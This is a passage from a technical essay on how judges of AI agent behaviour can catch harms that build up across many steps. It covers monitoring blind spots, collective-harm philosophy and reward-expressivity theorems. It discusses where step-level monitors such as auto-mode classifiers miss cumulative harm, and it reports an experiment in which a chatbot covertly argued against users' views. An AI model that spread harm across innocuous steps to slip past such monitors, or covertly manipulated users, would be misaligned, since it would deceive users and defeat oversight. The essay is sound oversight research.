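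Whether this method detects a harm depends on which details the summaries keep. Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and found 96% accurate enough for judging harm and 98% complete enough. But a detail that seems trivial in one interaction, such as which advertisement the agent clicked, may be the one that matters across thousands. The reports on whole records are harder to check. Reviewers read the report first, then read the underlying requests if they agreed that it pointed to a possible violation. This is a good way to find false alarms, but it could easily overlook a harm that the report missed.

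The case for using the method against click farms also rests more on reasoning than on results. Apart from activity by known testers, the most harmful behaviour Sumers and colleagues report finding was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Grouping by user could also miss a harm spread over many users. Anthropic has a separate system, Clio, that looks for patterns across users.

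### Could every step really be permissible?

In the cases so far, a judge with enough information can find something to object to. Philosophers have asked whether a harm could arise even if a judge that knows everything would accept each step. *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (Gunnemyr, 2021) describes collective harm cases as those where things get worse if enough people act in a certain way, but no single act makes a difference. According to the *inefficacy argument*, the outcome gives nobody in such a case a reason to refrain.

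#### The harmless torturers

The best-known example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers have a thousand victims, each wired to a machine. If each torturer turned the dial a thousand times on one victim, each would obviously be doing wrong. In Parfit's variation, as the New Statesman (2025) recounts, each torturer presses a button that turns the dial once on every machine. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

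Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, examines a version with one victim and a thousand people, each of whom can raise the machine's power by one level. The argument that each may do so has two premises:

- *No Threshold*: no level is worse for the victim than the level just below it, because the victim can't tell them apart.
- *Permissible*: if only one person's well-being is at stake, and an act leaves that person no worse off whatever else happens, the act is permissible.

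Elga shows that No Threshold and Permissible can't both be true. Two lotteries each have a thousand equally likely tickets. In the milder lottery, the tickets give the victim levels 0 to 999. In the harsher one, every ticket gives one level more, so the levels run from 1 to 1,000. By No Threshold, one more level isn't worse, whichever ticket comes up. By Permissible, someone may therefore choose the harsher lottery for the victim.

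But both lotteries give the same chances of pain levels 1 to 999. The harsher one only replaces the milder one's 1-in-1,000 chance of no pain with a 1-in-1,000 chance of horrible pain. That is plainly worse for the victim, so choosing the harsher lottery can't be permissible when nothing else is at stake. At least one premise must be false, though the proof doesn't show which.

Parfit thought that an act can harm people imperceptibly. If so, No Threshold fails, and each turn of the dial does a little harm that nobody notices. Shrader-Frechette (1987) objects that Parfit's arguments treat pain as the model for all harm and assume that comparisons of pain are transitive, meaning that if pain A is at least as bad as pain B, and B is at least as bad as C, then A is at least as bad as C.

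Parfit also argued that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. On that view, Permissible fails. The inefficacy argument challenges this view, because a torturer can ask what refraining would achieve if the others carry on.

The two answers call for different norm models. If each turn does a small harm, a model that judges single steps could in principle flag every one. But a norm model learns from people's reactions, and people who read about a single turn of the dial may see nothing wrong with it. If the wrong lies in the set of acts, the model needs information about which acts belong to the set, including acts by other agents.

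Many consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, reply that collective harms consist either of many small harms or of a few acts that trigger large ones. In the second case, each act risks triggering a large harm. Suppose the irrigation agent can't read the gauge, and its next watering is equally likely to be any of the first sixteen. The watering has a benefit of 1 but a 1-in-16 chance of causing the shortage, which is a loss of 30. The expected loss is about 1.9, which exceeds the benefit, so a step judge that uses expected outcomes should reject the watering.

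#### The self-torturer

In Quinn's (1990) *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, one person takes all the steps, which makes the case more like a single run of an agent. Someone wears a device that passes an electric current through the body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week the wearer can leave it alone or go up one setting and receive $10,000, but can never go back down. Quinn assumes that the wearer can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. At 1,000 the wearer has $10 million and would give it all back to be free of the pain. Each increase seems to bring $10,000 for no extra pain, so it is hard to say where the mistake was.

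One answer is that neighbouring settings do differ in how much they hurt. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, discuss a proposal by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy in which the wearer tries the settings many times and describes how each one feels. The wearer might say "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time at one setting and 4% at the next. The higher rate is evidence of slightly more pain, and at some point the extra pain is no longer worth $10,000.

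Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the wearer may care only about how the pain feels now. They add the case of a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same small, independent risk of cancer. The smoker always prefers to have the next cigarette but would not accept the risk of a lifetime's smoking. Because the risk and the pleasure are the same each time, there is no point at which the next cigarette stops being worth its risk. Under standard decision theory, the smoker has to change one of these preferences if the benefits simply add up. If one cigarette is worth its risk, then a thousand are worth theirs, since the combined risk is never more than a thousand times the single risk.

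Elson defends the standard theory by comparing the puzzle to the ancient paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but repeating this eventually leaves only five grains. The claim that a heap always remains must therefore be false at some step, even if nobody can say which. Elson thinks the same is true of "one more setting is always worth $10,000". Suppose, for example, that each payment is worth 5 and the pain at setting *s* is about 1.333 to the power *s* on the same scale. The tenth increase adds about 4.4 in pain and is worth taking, but the eleventh adds about 5.9 and isn't. A step judge with these figures could object at the eleventh increase, but nobody has them.

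Tenenbaum and Raffman think the whole series can be irrational even though no single choice in it is. They call a fairly pain-free life a vague project, like writing a book. No particular hour of typing is necessary for the book, but a writer who skips every hour will never finish it. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that this doesn't explain how the wearer should decide about any particular increase. A trajectory judge based on Tenenbaum and Raffman's view would have a similar problem, because it could reject the thousand increases as a whole without identifying one to block.

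Quinn advised choosing a stopping point in advance and keeping to it. White points out that this can't explain what goes wrong when someone never makes a plan and drifts to 1,000. On White's view, the wearer may go up a setting only if that step is part of a plan that would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not the wearer adopted one. To find such a plan, White borrows a method from Erik Carlson, which compares settings far enough apart to give clear answers, such as 0, 50, 100 and so on. If 300 is better than every lower setting on this list, but 350 is clearly worse than one of them, the wearer should stop at 300.

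This explains why the same step can be acceptable in one situation and wrong in another. Taking the extra $10,000 is sensible for someone who could only ever choose between 799 and 800, but someone who could have stopped at 300 should never have got that far. A norm model that learns from isolated scenarios is trained only on choices like the one between 799 and 800.

| Diagnosis | Claim it rejects | What a norm model would need |
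|---|---|---|
| Arntzenius and McCarthy | Neighbouring settings are equally painful | A finer measure of harm at each step |
| Elson | Every increase is worth the money | An estimate of where the balance tips |
| Tenenbaum and Raffman | A series of rational choices is rational | A verdict on the whole series |
| White | Comparing with the current setting is enough | A comparison with the start and all earlier stopping points |

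White's rule seems the most useful for a judge that has to act during a run, since the judge can apply it to the next step without an approved plan. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a program faster, and each change saves a little time but makes the code slightly harder to read. A judge that compares each version only with the previous one may approve them all. Under White's rule, the judge would compare the new version with all earlier versions and object once further changes could only lead to something worse than one of them. This requires a record of the earlier versions and a reasonable forecast of what comes next.

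A series of steps can go wrong even when the steps aren't tiny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes how reasonable choices between options that are hard to compare can together lead to a bad result. For example, an agent might give up a direct evening flight at $200 for a morning flight with a stop at the same price, then switch back to the evening flight, which now costs $250. Each switch is defensible if neither flight is clearly better, but the user ends up paying $50 more for the same flight.

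### When small steps don't add up

A long series of small steps may also do very little. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

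Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. A judge would have been badly wrong to assume that the eight weeks of covert persuasion had the larger effect.

One possible explanation is that small effects fade. Suppose each nudge moves opinion by *d* points, and a share *r* of the accumulated effect survives until the next nudge. After *n* nudges, the total is

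$$d\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}) = d\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

If a daily nudge moves opinion by 0.1 points and 90% of the effect remains from one day to the next, the total never exceeds 1 point. If nothing faded, 56 daily nudges would add up to 5.6 points. These numbers are invented, and the small effect could equally mean that the topic seldom came up or that the covert arguments were weak. In any of these cases, the number of steps is a poor guide to the harm. The number of waterings is also a poor guide at the reservoir if rain adds 4 units between them, because the level then never falls for long.

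Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because they assign people to openly persuasive conversations that chatbots can't force anyone to have. Still, effects that don't build up over time can add up across people. A 1-point shift throughout an electorate could decide a close vote, even though no single user's record would look alarming. People may also object to a chatbot that secretly argues against its users, even if it changes no one's mind. In that case the pattern itself is the wrong, as in structuring, so the judge doesn't need to measure the effect on opinion.

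## Which norms cannot be built from separate step scores?

Developers who already have a step judge can turn it into a judge of whole runs by scoring each action and combining the scores into one verdict with a fixed rule. This works for norms that can be expressed as separate scores for separate steps. For other norms, a few lines of algebra show that no choice of step scores gives the right verdict for every run, however good the step judge is.

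### Rules for combining step verdicts

Four rules are common. Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the scores of the *n* steps in a run.

| Rule | Verdict on the run | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ | A step counts the same whatever the other steps were |
| Worst step | The lowest *x* | One bad step settles the matter, and more of them change nothing |
| Product | *x*₁ × … × *x*ₙ | Each score is the chance that a step is acceptable, and the steps are independent |
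| Sum against a limit | Accept if the total cost is at most *L* | Small costs are tolerable until they use up a budget |

When step scores are added up, good steps can offset bad ones. If a theft scores −10 and a helpful act +1, a run with one theft and eleven helpful acts scores +1. Averaging has the same problem, and many routine steps can shrink the theft's effect on the average to almost nothing.

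Under the worst-step rule, good steps can't offset a bad one, which suits norms like "never steal". But the rule doesn't account for how often a step is repeated. If one watering is harmless, sixteen waterings get the same score as one.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so a sum of step scores can express any norm that a product of positive step scores can. But a single score of zero makes the whole product zero, so one step can rule out a plan, as under the worst-step rule.

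The same rules can combine scores for successive moments, and the verdict can depend on which rule is used. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. In one, country A gets 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and country B gets the same in the last two. In the other, each country gets 10,000 every month. Both schedules end with 40,000 doses per country, so a judge that scores only the final totals would rate them equally. But the gap between the countries' running totals averages 20,000 doses over the four month-ends and peaks at 40,000 under the first schedule, while it is zero at every month-end under the second.

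### How errors multiply

The worst-step rule also makes the judge's mistakes pile up. Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocks about 0.4% of ordinary actions. Suppose a developer used the same classifier to judge whole runs and rejected any run with at least one flag. If the errors are independent, the chance of rejecting a run of 500 harmless actions is

$$1 - 0.996^{500} \approx 0.87$$

To bring that down to 5%, the false alarm rate per action would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

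Errors within a run are probably not independent, since an agent often repeats similar commands and the classifier is likely to label them the same way. The average is still 2 false flags per 500 actions, but if they cluster, fewer runs will have any and those runs will have more of them.

The worst-step rule is good at catching runs that go wrong repeatedly. If a run contains three violations, each with an independent 17% chance of being missed, the rule misses all three only about 0.5% of the time. If there is only one violation, the miss rate is still 17%. If the harm is cumulative, a longer run only adds chances for a false alarm.

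One way to reject fewer harmless runs is to tolerate a few flags, which means comparing a sum with a limit. If errors are independent, a rule that rejects a run only at the sixth flag would reject under 2% of harmless runs of 500 actions, but it would also accept a run with five real thefts. A judge that blocks actions, like auto mode, avoids this tradeoff because a block doesn't end the run.

### Three classes of norm

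Suppose the judge never makes a mistake and can give any score to any action in any state. The scores are memoryless, meaning they depend only on the current state and action. The state may include the step number or the name of the person the agent is dealing with, but no record of what the agent did earlier.

A plain sum of step scores can easily express "never lie". Each lie scores −1 and every other step scores 0, so all honest runs have the same total and any run with a lie has a lower one.

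**Sums that need a limit.** An agent may read a file of passwords, and it may email a contractor, but it shouldn't do both in one run. (Order also matters, but this example sets it aside for now.) Let *r* be the score for reading the file and *e* the score for sending the email, with 0 for doing neither. If each act should carry no penalty when done alone, then *r* = 0 and *e* = 0. The score for doing both is *r* + *e*, which is also 0, so adding the scores does not penalize the combination.

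A limit on the total penalty solves this. If each act has a penalty of 1 and the limit is 1, either act alone passes, but both together total 2 and fail. The reservoir norm has the same form, with a penalty of 4 units for each watering and a limit of 60. Without the limit, the same penalties would still rank the forbidden combination last, but they would also discourage an agent from reading the file or sending the email even on its own.

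**Norms that are neither.** Suppose two people with equally good claims apply for a benefit, and the norm is to treat them alike. Let *g*₁ and *d*₁ be the penalties for granting and denying the first claim, and *g*₂ and *d*₂ the corresponding penalties for the second.

| First claim | Second claim | Norm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Grant | Accept | *g*₁ + *g*₂ |
| Deny | Deny | Accept | *d*₁ + *d*₂ |
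| Grant | Deny | Reject | *g*₁ + *d*₂ |
| Deny | Grant | Reject | *d*₁ + *g*₂ |

The two accepted totals add up to *g*₁ + *g*₂ + *d*₁ + *d*₂, and so do the two rejected totals. If a limit *L* separated them, the accepted totals would add up to at most 2*L* and the rejected totals to more than 2*L*. Equal sums cannot do both, so no memoryless sum with a single limit can express the norm. The worst-step rule also fails. It accepts the first two rows only if each of the four decisions is acceptable, and then it accepts the last two rows as well.

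A norm can also belong to this class because it depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the agent may email the contractor until it reads the password file, but not afterwards. Here are four possible runs of three steps.

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Read | Wait | Accept |
| Email | Email | Email | Accept |
| Read | Email | Wait | Reject |
| Email | Read | Email | Reject |

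The same argument applies even if the judge gives an email a different score at each step. In each column, the accepted pair and the rejected pair contain the same two actions, so their totals are again equal.

Many ordinary rules depend on order. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the examples of bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and hasn't been served, and of serving food only with hands that have been washed and not dirtied since.

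#### Several limits at once

The proof rules out one sum with one limit. Two limits are enough to judge whether the claimants were treated equally. Suppose granting the first claim scores +1, granting the second scores −1, and a denial scores 0. The total is then 0 if the claimants are treated equally and +1 or −1 if they are not. A judge that requires the total to be at least 0 and at most 0 gets all four cases right.

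Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives a similar construction and proves a general result for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. If no acceptable policy produces exactly the same pattern of visits to states and actions as an unacceptable one, some set of sums with limits separates the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones, with at most one limit for each unacceptable policy.

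The number of limits needed can still be large. Suppose that at each of ten steps an agent either flips a light switch or leaves it alone, and the norm is to leave the light as it was at the start. The number of flips must then be even, so 512 of the 1,024 possible runs are unacceptable. Any two unacceptable runs differ in at least two steps. Swapping one of those steps between them makes both runs acceptable and leaves their combined score unchanged. By the argument above, a limit that accepts every acceptable run can't reject both of the original runs. Each limit therefore rejects at most one run, and the judge needs 512 limits. A judge that can see whether the light is on only needs to compare its state at the start and end.

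Miura's limits also apply to a policy's average total, not to each run. An agent that flips a separate coin for each of two claimants treats them differently half the time. But it also grants each claim half the time, so its averages lie midway between those of an agent that always grants and one that always denies. Any set of limits on averages that allows those two agents must also allow the coin-flipper. A judge that applies the limits to each run will catch the coin-flipper whenever the coins land differently.

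### What the theorems say

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to say what an agent should do: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each, they proved that some tasks in some environments cannot be expressed by any Markov (memoryless) reward.

The proof uses two states and two actions, with the task of choosing a different action in each state. Swapping the names of the actions in one state turns this into the task of choosing the same action in both, which is the norm about like claimants. A norm that a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is, cannot be built from separate step scores either. In the two-state example, neither changing how the environment responds to actions nor changing the discount, the factor by which later rewards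 count for less, solves the problem.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- The reward is deterministic and depends on the latest state and action (and possibly the next state), never on earlier history.
- The policies are deterministic, and they too depend only on the current state.
- A policy's value is its expected total reward from the starting state.
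- How easily an agent learns from the reward doesn't matter.

Abel and colleagues normally require all the policies in an acceptable set to tie for best. They also consider a weaker test, in which each acceptable policy only has to beat every unacceptable one. The two tests differ in the same way as a plain sum and a sum with a limit. Abel and colleagues' example of a task that passes only the weaker test has the form "anything except both". The norm about like claimants fails both tests.

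Such failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, there were some sets that no reward could express. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies in a set became less alike.

A designer with a complete model of a small environment can use an efficient algorithm to find a reward that expresses a particular norm, or to establish that none exists. The algorithm assumes that the reward can take any value. A version of the problem that allows only a fixed set of values is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. This matters for norm models that answer only "okay" or "wrong", since they have just two values available. A reward that works in one environment may also fail in another, and some tasks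 can be expressed in each of several environments but not by the same reward in all of them.

#### Several norms, growing harms and lost options

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, extend the result to three families of tasks. Their standard is stricter because it requires a reward to rank all policies correctly, including the mediocre ones. A memoryless reward can always make one chosen deterministic policy the best. For example, a designer could get a benefits agent to treat like claimants alike by rewarding it for granting every claim. But a judge using those scores would penalize another agent that consistently denied claims, which the norm also allows. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter standard by arguing that training seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of imperfect ones matters.

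Their first family has several rewards, such as one for honesty and one for kindness, each with its own expected total. They prove that a single memoryless reward can reproduce a ranking based on those totals only if the ranking is equivalent to a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes rules that

- put honesty strictly first and use kindness only to break ties
- rank policies by whichever total is lower
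- count how many of the totals reach a minimum
- maximise kindness once honesty reaches a minimum.

The second rule requires memory. If each action earns a point for either honesty or kindness, an agent that wants to keep the lower total as high as possible has to know which total is lower.

The second family concerns attitudes to risk, but the theorem also covers cases where total harm grows faster than the number of harmful acts. Suppose each unwanted message carries a penalty of 1, and a designer wants the tenth to count for more than the first. Skalse and Abate show that if two memoryless rewards rank all conceivable infinite trajectories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one reward's totals are a rescaled and shifted copy of the other's. So no new set of step penalties can make the total grow faster than the number of messages. There are exceptions if the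 designer considers only the trajectories possible in a particular environment, such as one in which the agent can never return to an earlier state.

The third family of norms covers what an agent could do, as in "always be able to return to the starting point". In any one environment, a designer can list the states the agent can't return from and penalise entering them. But the list changes between environments, so no single reward works in all of them unless the norm doesn't really depend on what the agent could do. A norm model that scores states by their descriptions has the same problem if the descriptions don't show whether the agent can return.

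#### Where the memoryless score breaks down

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that a memoryless reward exists exactly when preferences over runs satisfy the four standard axioms of expected-utility theory and a fifth that the paper introduces. Roughly, the fifth says that putting the same step before two continuations can weaken the preference between them but cannot strengthen or reverse it.

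Under the norm about like claimants, granting the second claim is better than denying it if the first was granted, and worse if the first was denied. Under the password norm, sending an email and not sending it are equally good until the agent has read the file, but not afterwards. Designers can quickly test a norm by checking whether its verdict on a later step depends on an earlier step that the state doesn't record. If it does, memoryless scores are unlikely to capture the norm.

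### Putting the history into the state

All these proofs assume a state that leaves out the relevant history. The standard reply is to put it in. Alamdari and colleagues define this as adding a memory *m* to the state, along with a rule that updates it after every step:

$$m_{t+1} = \mu(m_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here *a* is the action, *s* is the state that follows, and μ is the update rule. A score that depends on *s*, *m* and *a* is again memoryless in the enlarged state.

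At the reservoir, suppose the judge's description of the state includes only the fact that the soil is dry. Every watering then gets the same score *w*, so *n* waterings total *nw*. If *w* is positive, more waterings are always better, and if it is negative, none is best. No value of *w* makes fifteen the best number. Now suppose the description also includes a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 with each watering.

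| Counter before the watering | Score for the watering | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 14 | 1 | 1 to 15 |
| 15 | 1 − 30 = −29 | −14 |

The total is now highest at fifteen waterings, and the judge gives the sixteenth a bad score before the agent carries it out. The judge doesn't need the counter if it can read the water level, which provides the same information.

The other norms need even less memory. For the claimants, the memory holds "no decision yet", "granted" or "denied", and the second decision scores 0 if it matches the first and −1 if it doesn't. For the passwords, the memory needs only one entry, which changes when the agent reads the file.

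With unlimited memory this always works, as long as the preferences satisfy the four standard axioms. If *u* is the value of a whole history, Bowling and colleagues let the score for a step be the change in value that it brings:

$$r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Here *h* is the history so far, *t* is the new step and *h · t* is the history followed by *t*. The changes in value add up to the value of the whole run. A step judge that reads the full transcript can therefore express any such norm in principle, but to score a step it must already be able to value a whole history.

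### What memory costs

Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough exactly when the tracked quantity takes finitely many values and a machine with finitely many internal states can compute it by reading the run one step at a time. An unlimited tally fails this test because it can take infinitely many values. In practice runs end, so the tally has a limit, and counting up to sixteen waterings takes only seventeen values.

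The number of combinations is a more serious problem. Separate tallies for ten people, each running up to 500, can combine in about 10²⁷ ways. A learning agent can't try them all, so it has to generalise from the few it meets.

Kumar and Yeoh (2025) measured the effect in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*. Their agent repeatedly gave two items to two of ten people. Two of the ten nearly always stood to benefit more than the other eight. An agent that kept a full tally of past benefits learned to share fairly in runs of up to about 500 steps, but in runs of 10,000 steps it was no fairer than an agent with no memory. This may be partly because the training budget of a million steps covers only 100 runs of that length, but agents that gave less weight to older benefits learned to share fairly on the same budget.

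A fading memory multiplies the old tally by a factor γ below 1 before adding the latest amount. If one step can add at most *u*, the tally stays below *u*/(1 − γ) however long the run lasts. Kumar and Yeoh argue that this also fits human judgement, since people give less weight to distant events.

For many norms, though, discounting past steps lets violations go undetected. If γ is 0.9 and each watering adds 1, the tally can never reach 10, so a judge that flags tallies above 15 would never flag anything. With γ at 0.99 and a watering at every step, it would flag the seventeenth watering, one too late. If the agent watered only at every tenth step, the tally would level off below 11, and the reservoir could run dry without being flagged. Discounting suits harms that fade over time, such as the effects of a weak argument, but not the loss of water that nobody replaces.

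Sometimes a smaller memory is enough to track a norm exactly. In a simulated lending task, Alamdari and colleagues wanted a bank to give similar numbers of loans to two groups. Their agent stored only how far one group was ahead, not both totals. They also reduced the amount of experience the agent needed to learn. Because the designer knows the rule for updating the memory, the agent can replay one real step with different memory values and work out what would have followed, so a single step can teach it about every possible value. This method did better than the alternatives they tested, both in the lending task and in one where a shop shared doughnuts among five customers.

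### Someone has to know what to remember

A counter of waterings works only while nothing else changes the water level. If a neighbour also draws from the reservoir, an agent relying on the counter would keep watering for too long. The right thing to track is the water level itself, and a designer who chose the counter had to assume that the count would reliably indicate that level.

Researchers often write such memories as *reward machines*, small state diagrams in which events trigger moves between states and each move yields a reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes them as keeping just enough memory to make a history-dependent reward memoryless again. An ordinary reward machine needs a labelling function that marks when a relevant event has occurred. For the password norm, someone has to specify what counts as reading the file, including whether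 opening a backup copy does.

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) removes the need for a separate labelling function and includes a method that learns the reward machine from experience. This method helps when the environment already gives the correct reward and only its structure is unknown. For a new norm, someone still has to provide the correct verdicts on whole runs that the method learns from.

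General-purpose methods also exist for particular forms of norm. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) points to "stock-augmented" learning, which suits goals such as keeping a total within a range. At the reservoir, the designer would still have to specify the total and the range.

The claimants are a harder case. A note of the first decision helps only if the judge can tell that the second claimant is relevantly like the first, which may be the most disputed question in the case. The note also makes the first decision binding. If the agent wrongly denied the first claim, the judge will penalise it for granting the second, even though the agent could satisfy the norm equally well by going back and granting both. To allow for this, the memory would have to record that the first decision can still be corrected, and the agent would need an action that reopens it.

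## How much harder is it to learn from one verdict per trajectory?

A trajectory judge can apply norms that no sum of step scores captures, but an agent that learns from its verdicts has to find out which of its actions to change. Suppose the irrigation agent waters the field on sixteen days and the judge rejects the run. The agent gets one number for all sixteen waterings, even though the first fifteen were harmless. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out how much each step contributed to the score of the whole run.

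### One score for every action

The simplest learning methods make no attempt to divide up the score. A *policy-gradient* method lets the agent act, looks at the score and then adjusts the policy's parameters θ:

$$\Delta\theta \propto w \sum_{h=1}^{H} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h)$$

*H* is the number of steps in the run. Each term in the sum is the adjustment that would make the action *a*ₕ more likely in the state *s*ₕ. The weight *w* is positive if the run went better than usual and negative if it went worse. Since the same *w* multiplies every term, rejecting a run makes all its actions less likely, including the harmless ones.

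Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models to reason, works this way. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, describe how it samples a group of runs from the same starting point and gives run *i*, with score *r*ᵢ, the weight

$$w_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the group contains four runs of the irrigation agent, scored 1 if the judge accepts them and 0 if it rejects them. In three runs the agent waters for fifteen days and waits on the last, and the judge accepts them. In the fourth it waters on all sixteen days, and the judge rejects the run. Each accepted run gets a weight of 0.58, and the rejected run gets −1.73. The rejected run lowers the probability of watering on each of the sixteen days, but the three accepted runs have a combined weight of 1.73 and cancel this out for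 the first fifteen, so only the last day's choice has a net effect.

The credit and blame for the harmless steps cancel out only because the other runs contain those steps too. If the agent sent the farmer a progress report only in the rejected run, the report would get −1.73, the same as the sixteenth watering. The agent would need more runs to learn that the report was harmless, and longer runs contain more such coincidences. If the judge rejects all four runs, every score equals the mean and the agent learns nothing from them.

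In a simple model, an agent picks at random between two actions at each of *H* steps. One action adds 1 to the run's total and the other subtracts 1. To measure the effect of one step, the learner compares the average totals of runs with each action. The true difference is 2, but the other steps add noise with a standard deviation of √(*H* − 1), which is 3.9 for 16 steps and 12.6 for 160. Reducing the standard error to half the true difference takes about 60 runs with 16 steps and 636 with 160. With a score for each step, two runs would be enough, one with each action.

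Part of this noise comes from the method. A learner that considers all the steps at once can treat each run's total as an equation. With sixteen steps and two possible actions at each, there are seventeen unknowns (a baseline and sixteen differences between actions), so seventeen suitably varied runs determine them exactly.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, turn this idea into a general method for *offline* learning, where the learner has a fixed set of recorded runs and can't try anything new. The learner knows the total score of each run but not the step rewards. It works in three stages:

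1. Split the recorded runs into two halves.
2. On the first half, choose the step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, by least squares.
3. Use these to fill in the missing step rewards in the second half, and give the result to any ordinary offline learning algorithm.

Their main theorem limits how wrong the fitted rewards can be about the value of a policy. Except with a small probability δ,

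$$\text{error} \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

*n* is the number of runs, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, *C* measures how well the data cover the policy, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The total reward for a run lies between 0 and 1, regardless of the run's length.

If runs become ten times as long and everything else stays fixed, the bound on the error grows by a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32. Because the bound shrinks only with the square root of *n*, keeping the same guarantee takes about a thousand times as many runs. That is a large increase, but it is polynomial in the length of the run, and many researchers had expected exponential growth.

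#### What the data must cover

The number *C* compares the new policy with the one that produced the data. If the new policy waters at level 40 on day sixteen in 50% of its runs, and the old one did so in 2%, the ratio is 25. *C* is the largest such ratio over all steps, states and actions. If the old policy never took an action that the new one takes, *C* is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee, because a learner can't find out how bad a sixteenth watering is from runs that don't include one.

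A much stricter condition would compare the probabilities of whole runs. If the old policy chose between two actions at random for sixteen steps, each sequence of actions had a 1 in 65,536 chance, so the ratio for a policy that always follows one sequence is 65,536. If the state records only the day, *C* is 2, since the old policy took each action half the time. Earlier analyses of learning from totals often depended on the ratio for whole runs, which is why such learning was expected to need exponentially more data.

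It is surprising that the weaker condition is enough, because errors in the fitted rewards can cancel out. The learner might set one step's reward 0.3 too high and another's 0.3 too low, and the totals would still match. It would then overestimate a new policy that took only the first of these steps.

The proof uses the fact that what happens after a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Suppose some routes to a well-covered state had built up an error of +0.3 and others −0.3. The same continuations follow both kinds of route, so they can't cancel both errors, and the fitted totals would visibly disagree with the data. All common routes to a well-covered state must therefore carry nearly the same error, and what follows must nearly cancel it. The errors before and after each state therefore also nearly cancel for a policy that stays within well-covered states.

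Yuan and colleagues later simplified the proof and improved its result for long runs. In their version of the key step, the fitting error grows with the square root of the run length, so if runs are ten times as long, learning takes ten times as many of them instead of a thousand times as many. This agrees with the simple model above.

Jia and colleagues conclude that if step scores work better than totals in practice, it is probably because of the learning algorithm, not because the totals lack information. This conclusion applies only where their assumptions hold. The most important assumption for norms is that a run's score is the sum of its step rewards.

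### Which step score is safe to learn from?

Developers who have only run-level verdicts often score each action by estimating how well the run will go after it. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage is a safe score to use. The Q-value is an obvious choice, but it can lead the agent to a worse policy.

The *advantage* of an action is its Q-value minus the average Q-value of what a reference policy μ would do in the same state:

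$$A_\mu(s,a) = q_\mu(s,a) - v_\mu(s)$$

Their counterexample has two steps. The agent first goes left or right, which earns nothing. On the left, a good action then earns 1 and a bad one earns 0. On the right, the good action earns 2/3 and the bad one earns 1/2. The reference policy goes left and would choose the bad action on either side.

| Route | True total | Total of Q-values | Total of advantages |
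|---|---|---|---|
| Left, good action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Left, bad action | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Right, good action | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Right, bad action | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

An agent that collects Q-values goes right and ends up with 2/3 instead of 1. A Q-value already includes future rewards, so adding up Q-values counts later rewards more than once. The first Q-value on the right is also calculated as if the agent will choose badly afterwards, which it won't. Advantages add up to the true total minus the reference policy's expected total, which is 0 here. For any reference policy, subtracting that constant doesn't change which policy is best.

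Suppose the reference policy at the reservoir waters every day for sixteen days. The first watering has a Q-value of −14, so using Q-values as step rewards would penalise a harmless act. The advantage of that watering is 0, because the reference policy would also have watered.

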